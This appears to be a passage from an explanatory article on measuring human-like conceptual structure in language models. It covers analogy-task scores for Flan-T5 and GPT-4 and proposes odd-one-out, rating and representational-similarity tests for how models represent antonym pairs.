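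Missing data can also raise the performance score. Flan-T5 chose the right story analogy 45 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for people, yet scored 0.711 because there was no information about its errors. A GPT-4 model came within six percentage points of people on another set of stories but scored only 0.472, because Donvito and Lieto judged that its errors were unlike people's. They assessed systems from the period between GPT-3 and GPT-4o and found no systematic tests of newer ones on these tasks.

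### What would count as human-like structure for antonymy

Researchers could adapt the odd-one-out task by replacing objects with word pairs. A set might consist of *hot*:*cold*, *big*:*small* and *hot*:*warm*. Someone who goes by the relation would reject *hot*:*warm*, and someone who goes by topic would reject *big*:*small*. Other sets could test finer distinctions between gradable opposites (*tall*:*short*), complementary opposites (*dead*:*alive*) and converse opposites (*buy*:*sell*). Ordinary people's choices need not follow linguists' categories, so researchers would first have to collect those choices and measure how far people agree.

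A model's structure would count as human-like if it predicted these choices about as well as one group of people predicts another. It would also have to clearly outperform a baseline that uses only the meanings of the separate words, their frequency and how often they occur together, because a good score could otherwise reflect only that *hot* and *cold* are a common pair. The model should also rank *hot*:*cold* above *hot*:*cool* as an example of opposites, and its answers should imply the same structure whether researchers ask for the odd one out, a rating or a list of examples.

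Those results would show that the model's answers have a human-like structure. To show that its internal states do too, researchers could use RSA to test whether the concept vectors for the word pairs are arranged as people's choices imply. They could then move the state for *buy*:*sell* closer to the states for gradable opposites. If this made the model treat the pair more like *tall*:*short*, the structure would be part of how the model judges relations. If nothing changed, the internal structure would still be human-like, but the model would be using something else to answer.
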